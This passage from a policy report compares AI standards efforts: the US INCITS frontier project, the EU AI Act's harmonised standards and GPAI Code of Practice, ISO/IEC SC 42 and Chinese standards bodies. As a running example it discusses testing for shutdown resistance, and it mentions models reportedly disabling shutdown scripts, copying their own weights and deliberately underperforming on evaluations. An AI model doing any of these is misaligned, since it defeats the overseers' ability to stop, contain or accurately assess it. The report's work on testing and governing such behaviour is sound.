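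The order doesn't make an INCITS standard binding, but government testers could adopt the standard's methods. Thirty days would be enough for millions of automated shutdown runs, but would leave little time to recruit volunteers for an uplift study and analyse the results. A standard that specified the tests in advance would let developers start preparing months earlier.

The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), alleges that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases" under unspecified criteria. If so, developers have a strong reason to want a published standard, because they could see what the government expected and point to their results. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact,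 but did not explain how the government would monitor it.

State laws offer a firmer route. According to ARI, three states require frontier safety frameworks by law. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and describe their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. They don't have to adopt any particular standard, but they must follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to comply with INCITS 594202x and then doesn't, California can seek a fine. A cautious legal department might therefore advise a developer to support the standard publicly without promising to comply.

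California's emergency services office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules for reporting serious safety incidents, if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A future NIST document on incident reporting could qualify. A developer that chose this route would have to meet the document's requirements, even though NIST couldn't enforce them.

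Outside frontier AI, Texas has gone further in rewarding companies that use NIST's work. Under its 2025 AI law, a company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. A similar clause in a frontier law would give developers a better reason to adopt the INCITS standard than a duty to describe their approach to standards does. It would also make the standard's content more important, because a weak standard would protect companies from liability.

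Procurement and bank supervision could push laboratories to follow voluntary standards without any new law. The testing centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, to help evaluate AI during procurement. The law firm Pillsbury advises clients to comment early on NIST's work on AI agents, because voluntary NIST frameworks frequently influence procurement and what financial regulators expect of banks. A laboratory that ignored a standard might then lose government sales or be unable to sell its agent to a bank.

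Congress could change all of these routes. Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bipartisan AI bill that would write the centre into law and add rules on frontier safety. It would also override many state AI laws. If the bill overrode California's disclosure rule without replacing it with a federal one, the INCITS standard would lose its most direct link to law.

### Should developers write the standard?

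Meserole argues that the INCITS standard "will ensure that frontier AI risk management keeps pace with the technology". The argument for this is that developers understand their models best and can change their practices without waiting for Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frontier frameworks in late 2023, before any American law required them, and twelve companies had frameworks by 2025.

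ARI accepts that developers should have "real input", but argues that "input is different from authorship" and that the government must set the standards. Its blueprint would replace voluntary promises with federal minimum requirements for the largest developers. The requirements would cover loss of control as well as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research.

| | INCITS standard | ARI's blueprint |
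|---|---|---|
| Who decides the text | A committee, under ANSI's rules | A federal regulator |
| Developers' role | Drafting and voting | Advice and evidence |
| Who must comply | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Developers that train with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend $100 million a year on training |
| Who checks | The developer or an outside body | Government examiners, perhaps later joined by accredited private ones |
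| Whether requirements can weaken | Yes, by revision | Methods can change, but safety margins cannot fall |

The record doesn't show that consensus standards keep pace. NIST's original risk framework took 18 months, its revision was unfinished eight months after the Action Plan, and the INCITS project had no approved text three years after the Forum's founding. Developers can change their own policies faster because they don't need anyone else's agreement, but this also lets them weaken a commitment just before releasing a model that would breach it.

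ANSI's balance rules address only part of ARI's objection. They can stop developers from filling most of the seats, but other members still depend on developers for much of the evidence. If three laboratories insist that a threshold is technically impossible, a consumer group probably can't run the experiments to show otherwise.

A standard built from developers' practices could still be strong. The peer ceiling in Stelling and colleagues' study was well above any single company's score, so INCITS could write a standard stricter than any existing policy using only measures that at least one developer had already promised. But most developers would then have to commit to much more than they do now, and might well vote for a weaker standard.

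ARI's alternative needs a regulator with enough staff to examine every large developer and enough independence to overrule them. The testing centre, with $10 million and no permanent director, couldn't do this today. ARI recognises the need for dedicated funding and hiring powers, and would eventually allow accredited private organisations to do some of the checks. Examiners would still rely on developers for access and technical information, but they could demand both rather than request them.

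A committee could sensibly write the test method while the government sets the limit. The United States already does this for lead in paint. Federal law sets a limit of 90 parts per million for consumer products, and laboratories can measure the lead with a method from ASTM, a private standards body. INCITS could write a comparable method for testing whether an AI model resists shutdown or assists with weapons, but no federal agency yet has clear statutory authority to set the limit.

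## The European Union: CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 and standards with legal effect

In the European Union, the AI Act states what an AI product must achieve, a standards committee writes the technical detail, and the European Commission decides whether to give that detail legal weight. So far the EU has used this arrangement only for what the Act calls high-risk systems. These include AI for sensitive tasks, such as sorting job applications or assessing borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, and for them the Commission relies on a code of practice.

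### From legal duty to presumption of conformity

The process starts with a duty in the Act, such as Article 17's requirement that the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, have a quality management system. The Commission then sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which lists the standards it wants and the articles they should cover. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after passing all the remaining steps.

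| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | Commission | CEN and CENELEC refuse it |
| Drafting and voting | JTC 21 and the national bodies | The draft is late or fails its vote |
| Assessment | Commission | The text doesn't match the Act, so it gains no legal effect |
| Publication of the reference | Commission | A member state or the European Parliament objects, and the Commission restricts or withdraws the reference |

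If any of these steps fails, the legal duty remains, but providers have to work out for themselves how to meet it.

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, and no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. These specifications also give a presumption of conformity. They are harder to ignore than a standard, because a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. But to write them, the Commission would need much of the expertise it sought from JTC 21. In July 2026, EU lawmakers still listed the late arrival of common specifications among the problems with the Act.

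The Commission sent its first request, M/593, in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed that request and replaced it with M/613, though CEN-CENELEC calls M/613 an amendment. The new request covers the same ten areas: risk management, datasets, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". Each must also have an annex matching its clauses to the Act, so that a provider can see which legal requirements it has covered and which remain.

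The request limits how much JTC 21 can borrow from SC 42. A harmonised standard may use an ISO or IEC text only if the text is compatible with the Act's definitions, aims and obligations, and with the EU's values. This makes it harder to adopt an international text unchanged as a harmonised standard, even if the same experts helped to write both.

### EN 18286, the first standard to finish

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard for the AI Act to go through the whole process. It describes how providers of high-risk systems can build the quality management system that Article 17 requires. That system must have procedures for reporting serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

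Suppose a recruitment system starts rejecting nearly every applicant over 50. Article 73 generally gives the provider no more than 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. The incident-reporting clause of EN 18286 makes the provider's duty to prepare for this auditable, and a table in the standard's Annex ZA links the clause to the Act. An auditor could ask who decides whether a complaint counts as a serious incident, who contacts the authority and whether staff know the deadline. An authority that later considered the procedure inadequate would have to prove it. Even with an excellent procedure, the provider would break the law if it reported the incident 40 days after learning of it.

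ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't serve this purpose. The British standards body BSI (2026) compared it with Article 17 and found nothing in it on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or planning for legal compliance. It contains measures for managing data, but an organisation can choose which ones to apply. It also calls for evaluating the organisation's performance, while the Act requires providers to monitor each high-risk system after they sell it.

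CEN and CENELEC nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 to their members for adoption as a European standard, with no plan to harmonise it under the Act. A company could therefore be certified to a European AI management standard without gaining a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The public enquiry on the draft of EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, reports that the draft missed both thresholds, for the number of countries in favour and for their share of the population. Members and the public had sent 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March for experts who wanted an answer reconsidered. The revised draft passed a formal vote.

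According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal on 14 October. The Commission's assessment and publication took about three months, much less than the drafting.

The wording of the law leaves a small doubt about whether the presumption covers quality management, which is in Article 17. The Commission's request described Article 40 of the Act as creating a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the system itself. An amendment adopted in July 2026 mentions a presumption for a wider group of articles that includes Article 17. A court would probably accept that EN 18286 creates a presumption for Article 17, but a cautious provider might keep other evidence of compliance too.

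### The drafts on risk, security and data

EN 18286 deals with how a company is organised. Standards that deal more directly with the product were still in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. By then, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in progress, including many that don't directly support the Act.

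| Subject | Draft | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to the Commission for review after completion in December 2025; still a draft in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| Robustness | Part of prEN 18229 in February 2026 | Not among the main drafts that Luxembourg listed in July |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026; still a draft in July |
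| Bias | prEN 18283 | Same timetable as datasets |

The risk management draft comes closest to setting a pass mark. According to ETUC, it includes methods for deciding whether a provider's precautions reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level. DIN, the German standards body, issued an English version dated June 2026, but its *AI Risk Management* (2026) page now marks that version as withdrawn.

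The dataset draft defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The bias draft covers bias that the provider or user did not intend, whether it comes from the data or the algorithm's design. For the recruitment system, a laboratory might use the dataset draft to check whether older applicants are missing from the training data, and the bias draft to check whether the finished system treats them differently.

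Robustness has the least certain status. In February, JTC 21 was preparing to send the Commission a draft on accuracy and robustness as the second part of prEN 18229. In Luxembourg's July list, the standard's three parts covered logging, transparency and human oversight, so the committee may have moved robustness to another document. Whichever document covers robustness will have to specify, at least in part, what Article 15 means by an "appropriate level".

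### Three years of missed deadlines

The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025. The JRC, the Commission's research service, observed in 2024 that committee members were struggling to agree on which new projects to start and what each should cover. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In April 2025 they said the work would continue into 2026, according to Euronews (2025). In June 2025 the Commission issued a replacement request with a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away, and JTC 21 missed that deadline too. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it for the last drafts.

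CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes measures that the two organisations' technical boards adopted in October 2025 to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition.

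Some of the committee's experts objected because the package let a few people settle the difficult questions before showing the rest of the working group a nearly finished document. Small organisations had the most to lose, since they had spent years attending meetings to influence that text. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that it had consulted the European organisations representing groups such as consumers and small firms, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. This answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about lost influence, because a comment on a successful draft might change nothing until the next edition.

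EN 18286 suggests that the objectors had a valid concern. If a few more countries had supported the draft in January, CEN and CENELEC could have published it without first answering its 1,288 comments. Because the draft failed, the committee had to answer them, and the standard still appeared within six months. But six drafts with similar problems would take far longer, and the boards had few other ways to save time.

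The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission first proposed tying their start date to the availability of standards, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. That would have spared companies from complying without standards, but also given opponents of the law a reason to slow the committee down.

Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start whether or not JTC 21 has finished. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, and cites the late standards as one reason for the delay.

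The postponement has a lasting effect because a provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company could therefore launch a recruitment system in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Providers that do have to comply will have little practical use for the presumption from EN 18286 before December 2027, but they have more than a year to prepare.

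### Frontier models and the Code of Practice

None of this work covers how a frontier developer should test for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. If Anthropic or OpenAI sold a recruitment system in Europe, JTC 21's standards could help the company show that the system treats applicants fairly, but not that the underlying model would refuse to help someone make a biological weapon.

The Act covers such models in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments,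 which closely resemble a frontier safety framework that a regulator can inspect. The table shows how the main ones apply to shutdown resistance.

| Part of the chapter | What a signatory must do | Application to shutdown resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Consider loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and look for other risks | Loss of control is on the list, so the developer can't leave it out |
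| Analysing risks | Run evaluations that meet the state of the art and try to bring out the model's full abilities | Send stop commands in realistic simulations |
| Accepting risks | Define measurable risk levels in advance and leave a safety margin | Choose a maximum failure rate |
| Reducing risks | Add safeguards and secure the model | Build an emergency stop outside the model |
| Reporting | Give the AI Office a report on the model by release, and report serious incidents | Report within five days if the model copies its own weights to an outside server |

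The Code goes further in several ways than the standards and drafts described in earlier sections. Signatories must let independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must also address the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms on a test. But the Code lets each developer set its own pass mark. One company could accept interference in 0.3% of runs and another in 1%, and both could comply if they justified their limits. The AI Office can challenge a lenient limit, but outsiders may never see it, since signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

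Even the organisational commitments need interpretation. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital policy department, examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. The Code divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the risk that a model resists shutdown, a board committee might oversee the risk, a senior executive own it, a central risk team monitor it and internal auditors check that the arrangement works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report interprets the commitment using the methods lawyers apply to legislation, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the part on responsibilities into a detailed checklist. A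 standards committee could use such a checklist as an early draft.

The Code took much less time to write than EN 18286. The AI Office started the process in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote three drafts and revised them after comments and meetings. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The chairs decided which comments to accept. No national body had a vote, so no group of countries could block the text. The Commission and the member states' AI Board then endorsed the Code as adequate.

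Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the first list. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but has to show compliance in some other way.

The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. In the 2026 regulation, EU lawmakers described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and stated that the codes give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. The duties themselves are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is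 higher.

### Turning the Code into a standard

Under the Act, the Code is a temporary solution. Article 55 lets developers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", and a standard could then give them a presumption of conformity. But neither the current request nor the further standards work that lawmakers ordered in 2026 would produce such a standard. The 2026 order concerns products, such as medical devices, that must comply with both the high-risk rules and older safety laws. Lawmakers also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU.

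A standard would give developers legal certainty and regulators a more precise description of procedures. It could also settle details that the Code leaves open, such as how many scenarios a shutdown test needs. Article 55 already requires developers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools", and NIST and the International Network are developing testing methods that could supply some of these.

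The strongest reason for waiting is the definition of "state of the art" in the Commission's request. JTC 21 must reflect techniques that practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". This is reasonable for recruitment software, but for frontier AI it could rule out many of the most important tests, because methods for detecting a model that hides its abilities are still experimental. A committee that applied the definition strictly might write a standard weaker than the Code, and developers would then have a legal incentive to follow the standard instead.

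The Commission could avoid this by starting with the parts of the Code that change slowly. Incident reporting and the division of responsibilities resemble what EN 18286 already covers, so JTC 21 could probably adapt that work. The Code could keep the tests and risk levels until laboratories agree on how to measure them. The AI Office can have the Code revised without a vote by national bodies, which matters when a new kind of model makes an old test useless.

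### Private authors and public law

CEN and CENELEC are private associations that normally sell their standards. Readers must pay to download EN 18286, and DIN charged at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management. The charges were a minor complaint when standards were purely voluntary, but they became a constitutional problem in 2016. In a dispute over building materials in Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, which meant that people had to pay a private body to read part of the law.

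Two nonprofit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people may need to read a standard to check whether a product meets the law.

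The ruling lets people ask the Commission for harmonised standards, and the Commission's 2025 request acknowledges that this may apply to the AI standards. Standards can still be sold, and the court left open whether copyright can protect them. ISO and IEC, whose sales would suffer if harmonised versions of their texts became free, have since brought their own case against the Commission. Free access to the finished standards also doesn't show how JTC 21 wrote them, because the committee's agendas and minutes remain closed to the public. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) pressed for more openness.

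The larger dispute is about who should decide. Critics argue that a private committee may reasonably specify the strength of a bolt but should not decide how much discrimination by a recruitment system is acceptable, because that is a political question about fundamental rights. Since the 1950s, EU case law has also limited how far institutions can hand discretionary powers to outside bodies. Defenders reply that elected lawmakers set the requirements, the Commission checks every standard before giving it legal effect, and companies may comply without using the standards.

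This defence is convincing in theory but weaker in practice. A small company can seldom afford to design and justify its own method, so it will usually follow the standard. The Commission's check also works only if it has enough experts to notice political choices hidden in technical ones. Closer checking would help, but it would take longer, and the Commission is already waiting for most of the standards.

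The Code of Practice avoids only some of these objections. Anyone can read it for free, and the Commission must publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate. But unelected experts wrote it too, and they left developers to propose how much risk of losing control of a model is acceptable.

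## ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: the international committee where the rivals already sit together

American and Chinese experts have worked together in SC 42 since its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. Both countries vote on its documents, so these are the best evidence of what the two already agree on. They have agreed on a good deal of vocabulary and on how a company should organise its work on AI risk, but not yet on a test for a frontier model.

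### How the committee works

According to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, the committee had 49 participating members and 26 observer countries in September 2025. It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, with more than 800 experts taking part. About a third of its member countries were developing countries.

Five working groups write most of the drafts, covering foundations (such as terms and management systems), data, trustworthiness, uses of AI, and computing methods. Six more groups work jointly with other committees on subjects such as testing, health and finance. National bodies nominate the experts, but under ISO and IEC rules the experts speak for themselves in these groups. An engineer from Microsoft and one from Alibaba can agree on a paragraph before their countries take a position on it.

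The whole committee meets twice a year for about a week, with around 250 people attending, half of them online. At these plenary meetings, it decides which proposals go to a ballot, appoints editors and extends deadlines. More than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, were due at the April 2026 plenary in Singapore, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the Singaporean government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG.

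Most decisions are unanimous, but countries can put an objection on record. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 decisions from a meeting in Versailles. Nine of them drew objections. The United States objected to four, all of them proposals for new projects, and the committee sent all four to a ballot anyway. The United Kingdom also opposed one of these, a Chinese-led framework for describing machine learning models, and seven countries abstained on it. The framework later became an approved project. The other three proposals had Indian editors, so rivalry with China can't fully explain the American objections. China didn't object to or abstain on any of the decisions.

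ISO lists 26 liaison organisations that may contribute to the whole committee, including the OECD and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Three others, including the European Parliament, take part only in particular working groups. As a liaison, the OECD proposed a project that SC 42 accepted. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the International Network of government AI institutes is on the list, so their experts must take part through a national delegation or another liaison.

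### What the main documents ask for

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of SC 42's five most relevant documents and series that is meant for certification. The table applies all five to an AI agent that might resist shutdown.

| Document | What it does | Use for shutdown resistance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Defines AI terms and concepts | Supplies words for degrees of automation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Recommends a process for managing AI risk | The developer would list the risk, judge it and decide what to do |
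| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requires a management system for AI | An auditor would check that the developer has such a process and follows it |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Recommends how to assess an AI system's impact | The developer would record who could be hurt if the agent kept running |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Covers the testing of AI systems | A laboratory could use it to plan and run a test |

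ISO/IEC 22989 grades systems by how far they can operate without people. The top level is a system that can change its own goals or intended use without outside control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places such a system in "the domain of science fiction". Smith helps lead SC 42's testing group, so this view probably has some support in the committee. TC260's latest framework cites models that reportedly disabled their shutdown scripts. Those models fall short of the top level, but they were evading control, which a scale of automation doesn't measure. SC 42 is amending ISO/IEC 22989 to define generative AI, and it planned an expert review ahead of ISO's regular review in 2027.

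ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005 contain guidance rather than requirements, so a company can't fail them. They are also very general. According to a later proposal within SC 42, ISO/IEC 23894 lists no sources of risk specific to generative AI and doesn't list the factors to consider when judging how likely a harm is. Likelihood is the hardest part of the risk to judge for a rare event such as shutdown resistance.

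The testing series began with a dispute over which committee should set standards for testing machine learning. In April 2024 the plenary in Seoul discussed a proposal from SC 7, the software engineering committee, for its own standard on the subject (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Six months later SC 42 created the 42119 series, which the two committees develop through a joint group. Part 2 gives an overview of testing AI systems. Part 3 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its purpose).

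### What a 42001 certificate shows

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls under nine objectives. A company chooses the controls it needs and must justify leaving any out. One control, A.6.2.4, requires the company to define and document its measures for verifying and validating an AI system, and to specify criteria for using them.

Suppose a developer's policy is to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons. An auditor would ask for the written test plan and the criteria, then pick a few recent releases and look for the results and the name of the person who approved them. If one release had no record, the auditor would report that the developer had not followed its system, and the developer would have to correct this to gain or keep its certificate. This check is useful because companies under pressure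 to release a model do skip steps.

But, as with other process standards, the auditor doesn't run the test or decide what result would be safe. A developer could satisfy the control with a documented rule that allows release if fewer than half the novices in a trial complete a dangerous task with the model's help. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Most countries have no law that defines unacceptable risk for dangerous capabilities.

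A certificate is also normally valid for three years, with yearly checks, which is longer than a frontier model stays current. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people make biological weapons. A customer could not have learned about that change from the certificate.

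SC 42 has tried to make audits more reliable. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, including that they have specialised knowledge of AI. Better auditors should catch more developers that ignore their own procedures.

### Frontier AI in the work programme

No project in SC 42's 2025 business plan is devoted to frontier or general-purpose models. The nearest mention is a "potential AGI related topic", which the working group on computing methods put five or more years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. China's mirror committee seems less willing to wait, since it already intended to seek international adoption of its own AI benchmarks, including frameworks for evaluating AGI, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

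Among existing projects, ISO/IEC TS 25568, on generative AI risks, comes closest to addressing catastrophic misuse. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024) warns that easy access to knowledge could help malicious users do harm without specialist training. It gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge and malware as examples. It also covers manipulation, false answers, copyright and leaks of personal data, but not loss of control. The specification would list sources of risk, say who is responsible for each and suggest controls, but because it offers guidance, it won't set a pass mark.

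The committee itself formally proposed the project, with Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. Countries had until 22 January 2025 to vote. The project went ahead, so at least two-thirds of the P-members voting must have supported it, but ISO doesn't normally publish each country's vote. Whichever way the United States voted, a committee with an American chair and secretariat is now developing a Chinese-led text that names weapons of mass destruction as an AI risk. The project's timetable runs to January 2027.

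Singapore's proposal is closer to a safety evaluation. ISO/IEC 42119-8 would standardise how organisations benchmark generative AI and how they red-team it (deliberately attack it to find weaknesses), so that results are reproducible and comparable. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, it is an approved work item for a technical specification. In September 2025 the committee had reserved Part 8 for a different subject, systems that keep learning after release, and expected to reach it in five or more years. The change suggests that a single country with a draft ready can alter the committee's programme quickly.

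The two agencies describe the specification as a way to help companies adopt AI safely, and they don't mention dangerous capabilities. But a laboratory testing whether a model will help with weapons must settle many of the same questions as one testing a bank's chatbot, such as how many attempts to make and how to report them. A common method for testing chatbots would settle some of those questions without anyone having to discuss weapons.

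SC 42 has also published a specification on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200, which had a Chinese editor. It covers whether an operator can observe what an automated system is doing and how control passes between the system and a person. A shutdown test could borrow these ideas. But SC 42 decided to ballot the project in 2021, long before anyone reported a model rewriting its shutdown script, and transferring control is a different problem when the system works to prevent it.

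The lack of a frontier project probably has several causes. Most member countries have no frontier developer, and their companies want help with the AI they buy. SC 42 prefers "horizontal" standards that suit every industry, whereas only a few companies would use a frontier standard. The countries with the most to contribute have reason to be careful, because a detailed test for weapons knowledge could help the people it is meant to stop. The United States is also still drafting its own text, INCITS 594202x.

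A shortage of material is a less convincing explanation. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), written outside SC 42, already adapts general risk management to general-purpose models, including frontier ones. A national body could propose a similar text as a first draft, but would then need at least five P-members to supply experts, and many countries have very few people who have tested a frontier model.

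### How texts travel

Countries propose their own work as the basis for international standards. Singapore built 42119-8 on testing tools it had developed at home, including a starter kit for checking applications based on language models. China's mirror committee aims to submit more proposals and turn Chinese standards into international ones.

National bodies also adopt international standards, and they label how much they have changed the text. An identical adoption keeps the technical content and may add little more than a translation and a national foreword. A modified adoption contains technical changes, which the national body must identify and explain. A looser match doesn't count as an adoption, even if the drafters took most of their ideas from the international text.

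By July 2025 China's mirror committee had adopted two key SC 42 standards, on terminology and management systems. The Chinese management systems standard, GB/T 45081-2024, is identical to ISO/IEC 42001. Singapore has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 and runs an accreditation programme for it, so auditors in Shanghai and Singapore can work from the same 38 controls.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, counts SC 42 membership and identical adoption of international standards among its indicators of a country's readiness for frontier AI. A country could do well on both without testing a frontier model. The report found that most of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

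The Vienna Agreement governs cooperation between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement governs cooperation between IEC and CENELEC. The European bodies can adopt a finished international text, or one side can lead a project while both vote on the same draft. Drafts on event logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and on evaluating language systems (ISO/IEC 23282) have both European and international status. The logging standard could matter for frontier safety, because investigators would need a reliable log to find out whether an AI agent received a stop command and what it did next.

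SC 42 and JTC 21 are both joint committees, which makes it less clear how the two agreements apply to them. SC 42 listed this as a challenge in 2024. A year later it reported continued cooperation on many projects and discussions about the agreements. Adoption in Europe doesn't by itself give a text legal effect under the AI Act, as ISO/IEC 42001 showed.

### One document in Germany and China

CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the risk guidance, unchanged, so Germany had to publish it as an identical national standard. A German developer therefore reads the same advice as a Japanese one and receives no grade for following it.

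Assessors use China's GB/T 46347-2025 to grade an organisation's risk management. The standard takes its description of the process from ISO/IEC 23894, but SESEC calls it "neither an adoption nor a modification". The drafters added their own risk levels, a list of risk elements and a way of calculating a score.

If a developer in either country found that its agent interfered with 1% of stop commands, it would follow much the same steps under either document: analyse the risk, compare it with its own criteria, choose a response and keep monitoring. Engineers from both countries could therefore follow each other's reports, but neither document specifies whether 1% is too high.

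The two countries' texts may diverge further on generative AI. In December 2025 China's mirror committee discussed a proposal for a national standard on the same subject as ISO/IEC TS 25568. Alibaba Cloud experts who contribute to the international text had drafted it. One of them said the national standard would borrow the international text's framework, but that the international technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The changes would be too large even for a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first. If they do, China's delegates will have a finished domestic standard to protect when other countries ask for changes to the international one.

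## Who holds influence inside the committees

Wael Diab has chaired SC 42 since 2017. He came to the post through ANSI, the American standards body, and ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists him as a vice president of Futurewei, the American research arm of China's Huawei. He would count as American in a tally of posts by country and as Chinese in a tally by employer, and neither tally would show whether he has changed the text of any standard.

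Most arguments about who controls AI standards rest on counts like these. The influence a post gives is easier to judge after looking at what people can do at each step of the work.

### Where influence enters the process

| Power | SC 42 | JTC 21 | TC260 | INCITS frontier project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a project | National bodies and some liaisons propose, and members vote | The Commission's request sets most of the work for the AI Act | State agencies approve; CAC proposed the agent standard | INCITS approves |
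| Running the committee | Wael Diab (Futurewei), with ANSI as secretariat | Sebastian Hallensleben in January 2025, with the Danish body as secretariat | Wang Jingtao (CAC), and Zhou Bowen (Shanghai AI Laboratory) for the AI group | INCITS, under ANSI's rules |
| Writing the text | Editors such as Qing An (Alibaba) | Editors such as Marta Janczarski (Microsoft) | A lead organisation, such as China Mobile for agents | Committee members |
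| Approving the text | One vote per country | Weighted national votes, then the Commission for legal effect | The Standardization Administration, for recommended standards | Committee ballot, then ANSI |

Whoever proposes a project chooses its title and scope, and often supplies the first draft and the editor. China uses this power heavily. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) cites a count by the Chinese market regulator, in which 29 of the 78 standards cover foundational subjects and 49 cover particular sectors such as smart cities. The regulator counted across ISO and IEC, so some of the 29 may belong to committees other than SC 42. If all of them belonged to SC 42, they would equal more than a quarter of the documents and projects it had in September 2025.

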